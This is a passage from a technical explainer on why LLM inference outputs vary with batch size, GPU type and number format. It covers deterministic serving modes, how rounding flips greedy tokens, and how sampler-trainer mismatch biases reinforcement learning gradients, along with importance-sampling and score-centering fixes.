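To stop matrix multiplication results from varying with batch size, Thinking Machines compiled one kernel configuration and used it for every batch size. This kernel was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's library. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger slowdown for the same kernels. On a matrix product from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they reached at most 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 trillion for NVIDIA's library. Zhao and colleagues found that the slowdown grows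 with the length of the dot products and shrinks when the output is larger, and they measured a slowdown of 36 times in the worst case.

Attention is the hardest operation to fix, because its sums run over the earlier tokens in the text as well as over the entries of each vector. A server first processes the prompt (prefill) and then generates one token at a time (decode). It stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The attention kernel can therefore process the 1,000th token with all 999 earlier tokens in the cache or with none, depending on how the server divided the work.

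Some kernels add up the cached and the new values separately, which can change the grouping. For example, if a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens take up three blocks and 48 new tokens take up two, with the last block of each group only half full. If all 128 tokens were new, they would fill exactly four blocks. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts fixes this, because the layout is then always the same.

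Splitting is also harder to avoid in attention. During decode each request contributes a single query, so a few requests with very long texts leave little work to share among the cores unless the kernel splits the sums over keys and values. Kernels usually choose the number of pieces according to how many cores need work, so 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 in one batch and two pieces of 500 in another. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead. With pieces of 256 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens always splits into three full pieces and one of 232, whatever else is in the batch.

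The scheduler, which decides what each batch contains, must also cut prompts at these boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the problem in SGLang, another open-source serving program. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive and the server can process at most 8,192 prompt tokens at once. By default it takes the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of the first prompt determines where the second is cut. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so it takes 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves room for 144 tokens unused. This makes the cut independent of the other prompt's length.

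### One prompt, a thousand times

To measure the effect on text, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

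The count of 80 distinct texts comes from one prompt, one model and one pattern of traffic, and other prompts could give many more or no variation. The repaired run is stronger evidence about the cause, because the differences disappeared even though the GPU's threads could still finish in any order.

The repair made serving slower. On one GPU running the smaller model Qwen3-8B, ordinary vLLM answered 1,000 requests, with 90 to 110 output tokens each, in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42, about 60 percent longer than ordinary vLLM. Thinking Machines attributed much of the slowdown to an attention component that vLLM's developers had not yet optimized heavily.

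### GPU counts, chips, library versions and experts

Batch-invariant kernels remove the influence of other requests on one particular installation. A different installation can still give different results.

Large models often run on several GPUs, each of which holds part of every weight matrix and computes part of each sum. A step called all-reduce then adds the partial sums. Changing the number of GPUs therefore regroups the additions, and Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two. The all-reduce step can also depend on the batch. One common version passes the data around the GPUs in a ring and starts different segments at different GPUs, so the order of addition depends on where a request sits in the batch. This order matters only with more than two GPUs, because two GPUs need just one addition for each number, and a + b always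 equals b + a. In its 2025 post, LMSYS reported that SGLang's deterministic mode worked on one or two GPUs but would need changes for more.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses differences caused by the number of GPUs. It describes kernels that arrange every sum as a fixed binary tree, with partial matrix products as its leaves. Each GPU computes one part of the tree, and the all-reduce step computes the rest. Using more GPUs changes which chip performs an addition but not which numbers are added together.

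Chip generations differ in their arithmetic as well as in their choice of kernels. Ordinary GPU cores follow the IEEE 754 standard for a combined multiplication and addition, so the same inputs give the same bits on every chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that tensor cores, which don't follow the standard, cut off digits instead of rounding to nearest when they line up numbers for addition, and that the undocumented details change from one generation to the next.

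Cooper and colleagues ran the same models on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100, in BF16 with greedy decoding. Depending on the model and benchmark, the output text differed between at least two of the chips on 31 to 100 percent of problems. They wrote matrix kernels that avoid tensor cores, compute in FP32 and add numbers in an order that depends only on the shapes of the matrices. In seven test cases, these kernels gave bitwise identical results on all three chips, while NVIDIA's library, also computing in FP32, did so in none. When the full models used the new kernels, the output differed in only one of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, by a single token. The researchers traced this difference to the attention kernel, which they had not replaced.

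The same study found a source of variation unrelated to rounding. The standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompts changed when a test ran past midnight. This produced apparent differences between chips in up to 38 percent of cases, so the study then used the same date in every prompt.

Software updates can change results on the same chip, since a new library version may select different kernels or tile sizes. Some libraries select them by timing several candidates on the user's machine. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on their three chips, it picked the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one chip changed the choice for one shape in nine, because the best candidates were almost equally fast and the timings varied. Reinstalling such a library on the same machine could therefore give different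 bits. Even with vLLM's deterministic settings, its developers guarantee reproducible results only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. The scores are rounded sums, so if two experts score almost equally, a change in the last digits can send the token to a different expert. The layer's output may then change by far more than a rounding error.

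The settings of the kernel that runs the experts can also depend on the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel reads them from a table, using the row closest to the number of tokens in the batch. For one Qwen model, all 18 sets of tuned settings happened to give identical bits, but for an attention kernel, two tile widths gave different values for 31 of 32 probabilities. Developers can't tell from the source code which settings change the results, so they have to measure.

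Some mixture-of-experts designs limit how many tokens an expert accepts from a batch. Other tokens in the batch could then fill an expert and send a token to a different one, even in exact arithmetic, and no choice of kernel could prevent this. *Detent* and *CoRun* base their guarantees on the assumption that a request's result in exact arithmetic depends only on the request itself, which such a limit could violate.

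### Deterministic serving in late 2026

Both vLLM and SGLang now have a mode with batch-invariant kernels, which is off by default. vLLM's is still in beta. Its developers have tested it on models including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen3, Llama 3 and several mixture-of-experts models. On several GPUs, it fixes the order of the all-reduce step, but it does not yet support some unusual layer sizes, for which the program can switch between all-reduce methods as the batch grows. The first version of SGLang's mode, in 2025, did not support mixture-of-experts models, but SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now gives an example configuration for one. FlashInfer, one of SGLang's attention kernels, cannot reuse cached prompts in this mode.

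LMSYS tested SGLang's deterministic mode in 2025 by running prompts 50 times in varying batches. The ordinary mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs for one prompt, and the deterministic mode always gave one. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, which compares all the logits for the next token bit by bit. Besides varying the batch, it divided prompts into different chunks, compared prefill with decode, and compared fresh calculations with ones that reused a cached prefix. The tests ran two small models in BF16 on one H200 GPU. The table gives the number of comparisons that matched for two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and one written in the GPU language Triton.

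| Model | Serving mode and attention kernel | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Prefill and decode (of 384) | Cached prefix (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, default, FA3 | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
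| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, default, FA3 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

Three of the four deterministic configurations passed every comparison on Llama, but all four failed some comparisons of every kind on Gemma. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, though a Gemma 2 model is. Qin and colleagues do not treat every mismatch as a bug, because a single differing bit in one logit counts as a failure here and would rarely change the chosen token. Still, the results show that a deterministic mode can be reliable for one model and not for another.

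Hardware can make a difference too. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* (2026), the developer monishver11 investigated a vLLM test that sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4 chips with batch-invariant mode on. The test generates text once by processing four tokens per step and once by processing one, and the two texts should match. According to a related bug report, batch invariance breaks on chips older than the H100 generation when vLLM uses certain methods of compiling or recording the model's operations.

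Qin and colleagues wrote their own serving engine, also named Vosti, and proved by computer that it is deterministic. Their definition requires two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler to produce identical logits and tokens at every position that both reach, whatever else the server is doing. One proof covers the scheduler and the key-value cache, and treats each kernel as an unknown function that always returns the same result for the same input. A second proof shows that the kernels behave this way, because they carry out the same operations in the same order for every batch size and cache layout. Neither proof needs to bound rounding error. They assume that the compiler is correct, and the definition does not require the results to be accurate.

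Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and both programs' default modes.

Published measurements of how much determinism slows a server vary widely. In 2025 LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34 percent with SGLang's two faster attention kernels and recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode lowered throughput by 24 to 36 percent on a small Llama model when many requests ran together. The slowdown seems to be greater for large models spread over several GPUs. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's mode lowered throughput by up to 74 percent on three such models, including DeepSeek-V3. On four H100 chips, Xin and colleagues found that the time per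 output token rose to 1.6 to 6.3 times its usual value in SGLang and 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM.

One deterministic request can also slow down the other requests in its batch. In an example from Gond and colleagues, a batch of 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of them required deterministic output, SGLang moved the whole batch to the slower kernels and the total fell to 415.

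Several newer systems try to recover the lost speed:

- LLM-42, the system of Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size. Since most kernels treat every batch of the same shape alike, the recomputation is repeatable. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched, and it always replaces the cached keys and values with the recomputed ones. In the example above, it produced 911 tokens per second.
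- CoRun processes each prompt by itself. During decode it always runs a batch of the same size, 256 in the experiments, and fills empty places with dummy tokens. This relies on position invariance and works well on a busy server, but wastes most of the work when few requests are running.
- Detent keeps fast kernels that are batch-invariant in themselves and fixes the few values through which the batch influences the choice among them. Xin and colleagues report 1.04 to 1.17 times the ordinary time per token.

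DeepSeek built its own batch-invariant kernels for training and serving DeepSeek-V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the decoding overhead as negligible, although the kernels don't use split-K. One reason for building them was to get bitwise-identical results in training and serving, which matters for reinforcement learning.

None of these three systems guarantees bitwise-identical results on a different type of GPU. CoRun's guarantee also does not cover changes in kernel version, number format or number of GPUs.

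Users of commercial interfaces have less control because they cannot choose the kernels or see the hardware. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI lets users set a random seed and returns a "fingerprint" that helps them notice changes in its systems, but it promises only "mostly consistent" results. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, in which case even fully deterministic kernels would not reproduce an old answer.

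Joshi and colleagues argue that bitwise determinism is the wrong default goal, because a language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and a single fixed answer hides how often the others would appear, including rare harmful ones. This is a good reason not to judge a model by one greedy answer per prompt, but it is not an argument against batch-invariant kernels, which also work with random sampling. SGLang's sampler adds noise to the logits and computes that noise from the request's seed alone. With batch-invariant kernels, a tester can therefore draw hundreds of answers using different seeds and reproduce any of them by reusing its seed.

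## How a tiny numerical difference becomes a different answer

Under greedy decoding, rounding affects the text only if it changes which logit is the largest. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition. Suppose one calculation gives the top token a logit a and a rival a smaller logit b. A second calculation rounds differently and shifts these logits by eₐ and e_b. The rival overtakes the top token exactly when

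e_b − eₐ > a − b.

A rival overtakes the top token only if rounding raises its logit, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. If no logit shifts by more than E, the worst case lowers the top token's logit by E and raises the rival's by E, so a gap above 2E rules out a change. A smaller gap makes a change possible, but only if the errors favour the rival.

### A tie between "know" and "have"

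Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the same prompt produced different next tokens on two set-ups in BF16. On the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On the second, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent for "know".

The gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the second gap is ln(46.65/46.64), or about 0.0002. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for logits of that size, only a gap above 0.125 would be sure to remain after rounding. That is almost 600 times the actual gap.

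The logit gap on the first set-up was ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125, exactly one BF16 step in that range. Two BF16 numbers of this size cannot differ by 0.0002, so on the second set-up the stored logits were probably equal and the 0.0002 difference arose in a later step.

Exact ties between the top two logits are common in BF16. Du and colleagues ran the small model TinyLlama on 100 maths problems in BF16 and in FP16, and 59 of the outputs differed. In 30 of those 59, the top two logits were tied in BF16 at the point where the texts diverged. In the outputs that agreed, the median gap between the top two logits at comparable positions was 5.9. The rounding error inherited from earlier layers was about the same in both groups, so the size of the gap largely determined whether the outputs differed.

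When logits tie, the software's tie-breaking rule determines which token is chosen. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that PyTorch takes the token with the lowest ID in the vocabulary, while a parallel kernel in the serving program LMDeploy picks arbitrarily. Switching LMDeploy to PyTorch's rule changed one model's score on a science benchmark by 3.5 percentage points.

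### How often the gap is small enough

Cooper and colleagues measured the gap at 2.6 million positions in the output of three models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. About 1 percent of positions had a gap below 0.1, and about 0.01 percent had a gap below 0.001. In BF16, switching to a different type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063.

The share of positions where the top two tokens' scores differ by less than a given amount is roughly proportional to that amount, for amounts below 0.1. Ten times smaller rounding errors therefore change about a tenth as many tokens, but no finite precision guarantees that none will change.

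The size of the shifts depends on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a model with half a billion parameters on 32,640 positions, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. Batching changed the top token at 320 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The smallest nonzero shift was exactly eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, as expected, because BF16 has three fewer fraction bits.

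They also found that batch size had no effect when the sequences were 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens, more than half of the gaps shifted in batches of 8 or 16. A tester who tried only the longer sequences would have concluded that the model was repeatable.

### Why long outputs diverge

If each token independently changes with probability p, an output of L tokens stays identical with probability (1 − p)ᴸ. For p = 1/10,000, about 90 percent of 1,000-token outputs stay identical, but only 37 percent of 10,000-token outputs do.

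Measured rates in BF16 are much higher than that. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched and unbatched runs of five models with up to 14 billion parameters. Counting only positions up to the first difference, between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of tokens changed. At a rate of 0.5 percent, about 61 percent of 100-token outputs would stay identical, but fewer than 1 percent of 1,000-token outputs would.

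The chances are not independent, because close calls cluster where a model is uncertain, but the formula works fairly well. Cooper and colleagues used it to predict how many outputs would differ between GPUs in 18 test cases, and the median prediction was 1.5 times the measured value. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) studied speculative decoding, in which a program guesses several tokens and checks them all in one pass of the model. In exact arithmetic this gives the same text as ordinary greedy decoding. With a small Qwen model in BF16, 32 percent of outputs had diverged by token 64 and 60 percent by token 128, compared with the 54 percent expected by then if outputs had diverged at a constant rate.

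Rounding error can change a model's answer without building up over the text. Chu and colleagues tracked how far the stored keys and values of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model drifted from a reference run. The difference stayed flat until the first changed token, when the model began continuing a different text, and then jumped by a factor of more than 40.

Outputs with different wording can still give the same answer. When Du and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of programming problems in BF16 and FP16, only 26 percent of the outputs matched token for token, but the programs had the same pass or fail result on 98 percent of problems. On 100 maths problems, however, 19 answers changed between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the total score changed by just one point. For a Llama model that scored much higher on the maths problems,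 only 2 percent of answers changed in this way.

### One model, twelve set-ups

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on their twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy (in percentage points) and output length (in tokens) across the twelve set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

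| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

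Output lengths vary so much for the reasoning models partly because they could write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two. Researchers trying to make reasoning models more concise measure success by output length, so they could mistake the effect of a change of GPU for an improvement in their method.

The 9.15-point figure needs careful interpretation because the test has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On A100 chips, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16, depending on the set-up, and always 13 in FP32. Thirty flips of a coin that lands heads 45 percent of the time would give about the same spread. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

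On the larger test, MATH500, 99.6 percent of that model's outputs differed between at least two set-ups in BF16, compared with 86 percent in FP16 and 5.8 percent in FP32. The first difference appeared after an average of 65 tokens in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32.

### LayerCast and cheaper remedies

Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and time, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each weight matrix to FP32 just before multiplying by it, so all the arithmetic is in FP32. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32. In tests on six set-ups, LayerCast gave the same AIME'24 score every time, and fewer than 3.4 percent of outputs diverged.

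Chu and colleagues found that LayerCast took about 4.5 to 4.7 times as long as ordinary BF16 on one type of GPU, for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Cooper and colleagues point out that LayerCast writes a full FP32 copy of each matrix on every pass, so the chip still has to read FP32 weights from memory. Their own FP32 kernels convert the weights inside the processor's registers and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast. LayerCast also leaves the order of addition to NVIDIA's library, and up to 0.5 percent of its outputs still differed between GPU types.

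Since rounding error can change only tokens with a small gap, a server can also keep the fast BF16 kernels and recompute just those tokens. Chu and colleagues built MarginGate to do this. For Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing the 18.6 percent of tokens with a gap below 4 made all the tested outputs match the reference. This took 29 percent longer than plain BF16, while LLM-42, which recomputes every token, took 65 percent longer.

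The 2E rule is hard to apply in practice. The largest logit error that Chu and colleagues measured for this model was 0.91, so a threshold of about 1.8 should have been enough, but 1.7 percent of outputs still differed at a threshold of 2. Errors on other prompts can exceed the largest one measured. One reasoning model needed a threshold of 16, which meant recomputing half of its tokens.

Khan and Kumar R tried a similar check with speculative decoding, but 58 of 100 outputs still differed from the reference, compared with 61 without the check. The recomputed tokens still used cached keys and values from the fast passes, which carried their own rounding errors. Rebuilding the cache removed every difference but took 7.2 passes of the model per token instead of one.

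Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to fix this by penalizing small gaps during fine-tuning. The share of maths answers that changed with batch size fell from 54 to 38 percent, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. The remaining changes happened at gaps of about the same size as before, because training did not alter the hardware's rounding errors.

### Comparing models on one greedy run

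Suppose two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 1 point across set-ups, about what Yuan and colleagues found on MATH500 in BF16. If the variations are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a lead of a point or two may disappear on different hardware. Running both models on the same machine makes the comparison repeatable, but the lower-scoring model could still score higher on another machine.

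Measurements from 2026 extend to somewhat larger models. Pape and colleagues ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in FP16 on five serving programs and a reference implementation. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU type the same and used a batch size of one. The largest difference was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of school maths problems.

Most of that difference came from hidden settings. The serving program Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt and applied a penalty for repeated words by default. Turning off the penalty raised the model's score by 11.7 points. Numerical effects were smaller, raising some scores and lowering others. For example, reusing cached prompts regroups the sums, and turning off this reuse changed one score on GPQA, a test of 198 science questions, by 3.5 points, or seven questions.

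For the two 30-billion-parameter models, scores differed between programs by up to 5.3 points on GPQA but by less than 0.4 points on the school maths problems. Pape and colleagues did not separate rounding from other causes for these models. The order of the models matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark. In the exception, the two models were half a point (one question) apart, and the program had also added an extra token to one model's prompts.

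Even a repeatable greedy run can misrepresent a model. In FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 43 percent of the AIME'24 problems on every set-up that Yuan and colleagues tried. When they sampled 64 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.7, it averaged between 53 and 56 percent in all three formats. Greedy decoding therefore made the model noticeably worse at these problems, while BF16 did not.

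One possible reason is that greedy decoding can trap a model in a loop, because it always picks the most probable token, even when that token continues the repetition. Pape and colleagues mention repetition as a problem for this model. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that for eight of ten affected models, endless outputs became steadily rarer as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. For one 80-billion-parameter model with 200,000 tokens of context, 4.8 percent of greedy answers ran past the length limit.

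Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers per question and reporting the average accuracy, average length and error bars. They advise researchers who can do only one greedy run to use FP32. Pape and colleagues also ask researchers to report the serving program, its version and the score on each question, so that others can compare two models question by question.

### Are identical outputs the right goal?

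Joshi and colleagues object to determinism on wider grounds. They distinguish bitwise determinism from distributional reproducibility, where answers vary but their frequencies stay the same, and semantic stability, where the wording varies but the meaning does not. They argue that the last two matter more for most purposes. Some methods need varied answers. For example, one samples many solutions to a maths problem and takes a vote, which would be pointless if every solution were the same. If a system is deterministic, an attacker who has found a harmful prompt can also rely on it every time.

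These are good arguments for sampling, but rounding error is a poor source of variety. If a model gives one token 90 percent probability and another 10 percent, sampling picks the second token one time in ten. Their logits are 2.2 apart, while the typical BF16 shift that Cooper and colleagues measured was 0.063, so rounding alone would almost never change the choice to the second token. Rounding varies the text only at near-ties, and its effects depend on details such as batch size that are unrelated to the model's uncertainty. Joshi and colleagues themselves want variation to reflect that uncertainty rather than numerical noise.

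They also accept that bitwise determinism is very valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits. A developer who changes a serving program and sees a different answer needs to know whether the new code caused it or the request landed in a different batch. Cooper and colleagues say that banks, hospitals and law firms may have to reproduce a model's exact response for an auditor, and that developers may want to undo or replay a software agent's steps.

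Reproducing an answer requires the same number format as well as a deterministic server. Du and colleagues found that BF16 and FP16 each gave the same text on every run, but TinyLlama's answers differed between the two formats on 59 to 70 percent of prompts. An auditor who replays an FP16 answer in BF16 could wrongly conclude that someone had altered the model, so the log has to record the number format along with the prompt, the seed, the software version and the chip.

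## Reinforcement learning when sampling and training round differently

A token may have a probability of 0.504 on one machine and 0.500 on another. This difference can matter in reinforcement learning, because the training program uses these probabilities to update the model hundreds or thousands of times, although someone reading a chatbot's answer will not notice it.

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to work through maths and programming problems by trial and error. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checking program scores each one (often 1 for right and 0 for wrong), and a training step makes the tokens in the better answers more probable. Sampling and training usually run in separate programs. The sampler, an inference engine such as vLLM, writes the answers one token at a time. The trainer then reads each finished answer in a single pass,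 recomputes the probability of every token and calculates the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. The two programs use different kernels, each suited to its own job, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch.

Let p(yₜ) be the probability that the trainer gives the token yₜ after the text before it, and q(yₜ) the probability that the sampler gives it. The per-token difference is

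δₜ = log p(yₜ) − log q(yₜ).

A δₜ of 0.01 means that the trainer's probability is about 1 percent higher. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) examines one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote in BF16 about a competition maths problem. The sampler and the trainer nearly agreed on most tokens, but after "The problem states", the sampler continued with "that", while the trainer's most probable token was a colon followed by a blank line. In a training run with a smaller model, the average difference per batch stayed small, but the largest came close to 1.0, so one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

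### Why the gradient is biased

Training tries to maximize the average reward of the answers that the model writes. If R is the reward of an answer y, the gradient of this average is

E_p[R × ∇log p(y)],

where E_p is the average over answers drawn with the trainer's probabilities. The vector ∇log p(y), called the score, points in the direction that makes y more probable. The formula is valid only if the answers come from p. In practice they come from q, so the trainer computes E_q[R × ∇log p(y)], which is generally a different vector.

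Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain the error with a task that always gives a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, so the average update should be zero. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1, which makes the average update zero when the sampling and training programs agree, but not when they disagree.

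Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the trainer gives each a probability of 50 percent while the sampler gives them 52 and 48. The sampler then picks the first token slightly too often, and the average update raises that token's logit in proportion to 0.52 − 0.50, which moves the trainer towards the sampler. If the sampler never changed, the trainer would stop at 52 percent. But the system regularly copies the trainer's new weights to the sampler, whose rounding may again favour the first token. If rounding always added 0.08 to the gap between the logits, and the trainer caught up fully each time, the first token would reach 88 percent after 25 cycles. Real rounding errors are less consistent, but any consistent part accumulates in the same way.

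In general, the average update after a given piece of text splits into two terms:

E_q[R × s] = E_q[R] × s̄ + Cov_q(R, s),

where s is the score of the next token and s̄ is its average under the sampler. Marek and Ryabinin call E_q[R] × s̄ the drift and the covariance the signal. Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. Most systems subtract the average reward of a group of answers to the same problem from each answer's reward, and call the result the advantage. This shrinks the drift without removing it. A half-written answer that is on the right track still has a positive expected advantage, and one that already contains a mistake has a negative one.

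They tested this explanation on Countdown, a game where players use arithmetic to reach a target number, by slightly altering the sampler's weights. When they never updated the sampler, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When they refreshed it after every step, those rewards were the least stable and group-averaged rewards the most stable. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, which would also explain why a model can learn safely from text written by a different model, where the mismatch is far larger but the teacher does not change.

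Even with a correct gradient, training would still have a problem that Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. Training searches for the weights that earn the highest reward when the trainer's arithmetic produces the answers, but users get their answers from the inference engine. The weights that are best under the trainer's arithmetic may not be best under the inference engine's.

### Reweighting and centering

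Importance sampling corrects the bias by multiplying each answer's contribution by the ratio ρ = p(y)/q(y):

E_p[R × ∇log p(y)] = E_q[ρ × R × ∇log p(y)].

In the two-token example, the first token gets a weight of 0.50/0.52, about 0.96, and the second 0.50/0.48, about 1.04. The average update is then zero again.

For a whole answer, ρ is the product of the ratios of all its tokens, and its logarithm is the sum of the δₜ. Suppose these differences are independent and typically about 0.02 in size. Over 5,000 tokens their sum is typically about 1.4, so ρ is often near 4 or near a quarter. A few answers then dominate the gradient, which becomes very noisy. Practical methods limit the ratio with a threshold C, at the cost of some bias:

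- Truncated importance sampling replaces ρ with min(ρ, C).
- Masked importance sampling keeps ρ if it is at most C and otherwise discards the contribution.

According to Qi and colleagues, Feng Yao and co-authors proposed token-level truncation in 2025. Jiacai Liu and co-authors argued that this leaves a bias and applied a mask to whole answers instead. Token-level ratios correct the choice of the next token but not the probability that the sampler reached the preceding text.

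Both corrections were added to GRPO, a common algorithm that uses group-averaged rewards and clips the update once a token's probability has moved too far. Clipping alone does not remove the mismatch. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) points out that GRPO's ratio often compares the trainer with an earlier version of itself, so it starts at exactly 1 even if the sampler computes different probabilities. Qi and colleagues estimate that the extra pass needed to compute the correction adds about 25 percent to the cost of training.

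A fixed threshold also treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that a token's ratio equals

p + (1 − p) × exp(ε),

where ε is the difference between the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), that the two programs give the token. If exp(ε) is 3, the ratio is 2 for a token with a probability of 0.5 but only 1.02 for one with 0.99. In their measurements the spread of ε hardly depended on the token's probability, so a fixed cap on the ratio mostly affects uncertain tokens. They cap exp(ε) instead, which gives a ratio limit of 1 + λ(1 − p). With their default λ of 2.3, the limit is 2.15 at a probability of 0.5 and about 1.02 at 0.99.

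This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, where a change of expert can produce a very large ε. On one trained model of this kind, the theoretical bound on the gradient's error was more than twenty times larger with exact ratios than with no correction. Each of three models trained on school maths problems had its highest average score across five maths tests with the new cap. Qwen1.5-MoE averaged 34.8 percent with the new cap, 31.4 with a fixed cap of 2 and 31.0 with no correction. It averaged 34.2 with IcePop, an existing method that masks tokens with ratios outside a fixed range.

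Score centering, the method of Marek and Ryabinin, subtracts the average score under the sampler:

s̃ = s − s̄.

This makes the drift exactly zero. The subtracted term does not depend on which token the sampler happened to draw, so a rare token cannot produce a huge weight. It does require the sampler's probability for every possible token. Qwen3 has about 152,000 of them, and storing all their log-probabilities for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. The sampler therefore records only the 128 most probable tokens at each position, a set H, and the trainer's probabilities stand in for the rest. The loss for one token is

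L = −R × (log p(yₜ) − Σ [q_v − κp_v] × log p_v),

where the sum runs over the tokens v in H. The factor κ is the probability that the sampler leaves for tokens outside H, divided by the probability that the trainer leaves for them. The trainer treats the square bracket as a constant when it computes the gradient. Runs with this version finished within 1 percent of the time that other methods took.

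Centering leaves one error, because it computes the covariance using the sampler's probabilities instead of the trainer's. The error is harmless while the two sets of probabilities are close, but it matters when the sampler's weights are out of date.

### Switching from BF16 to FP16

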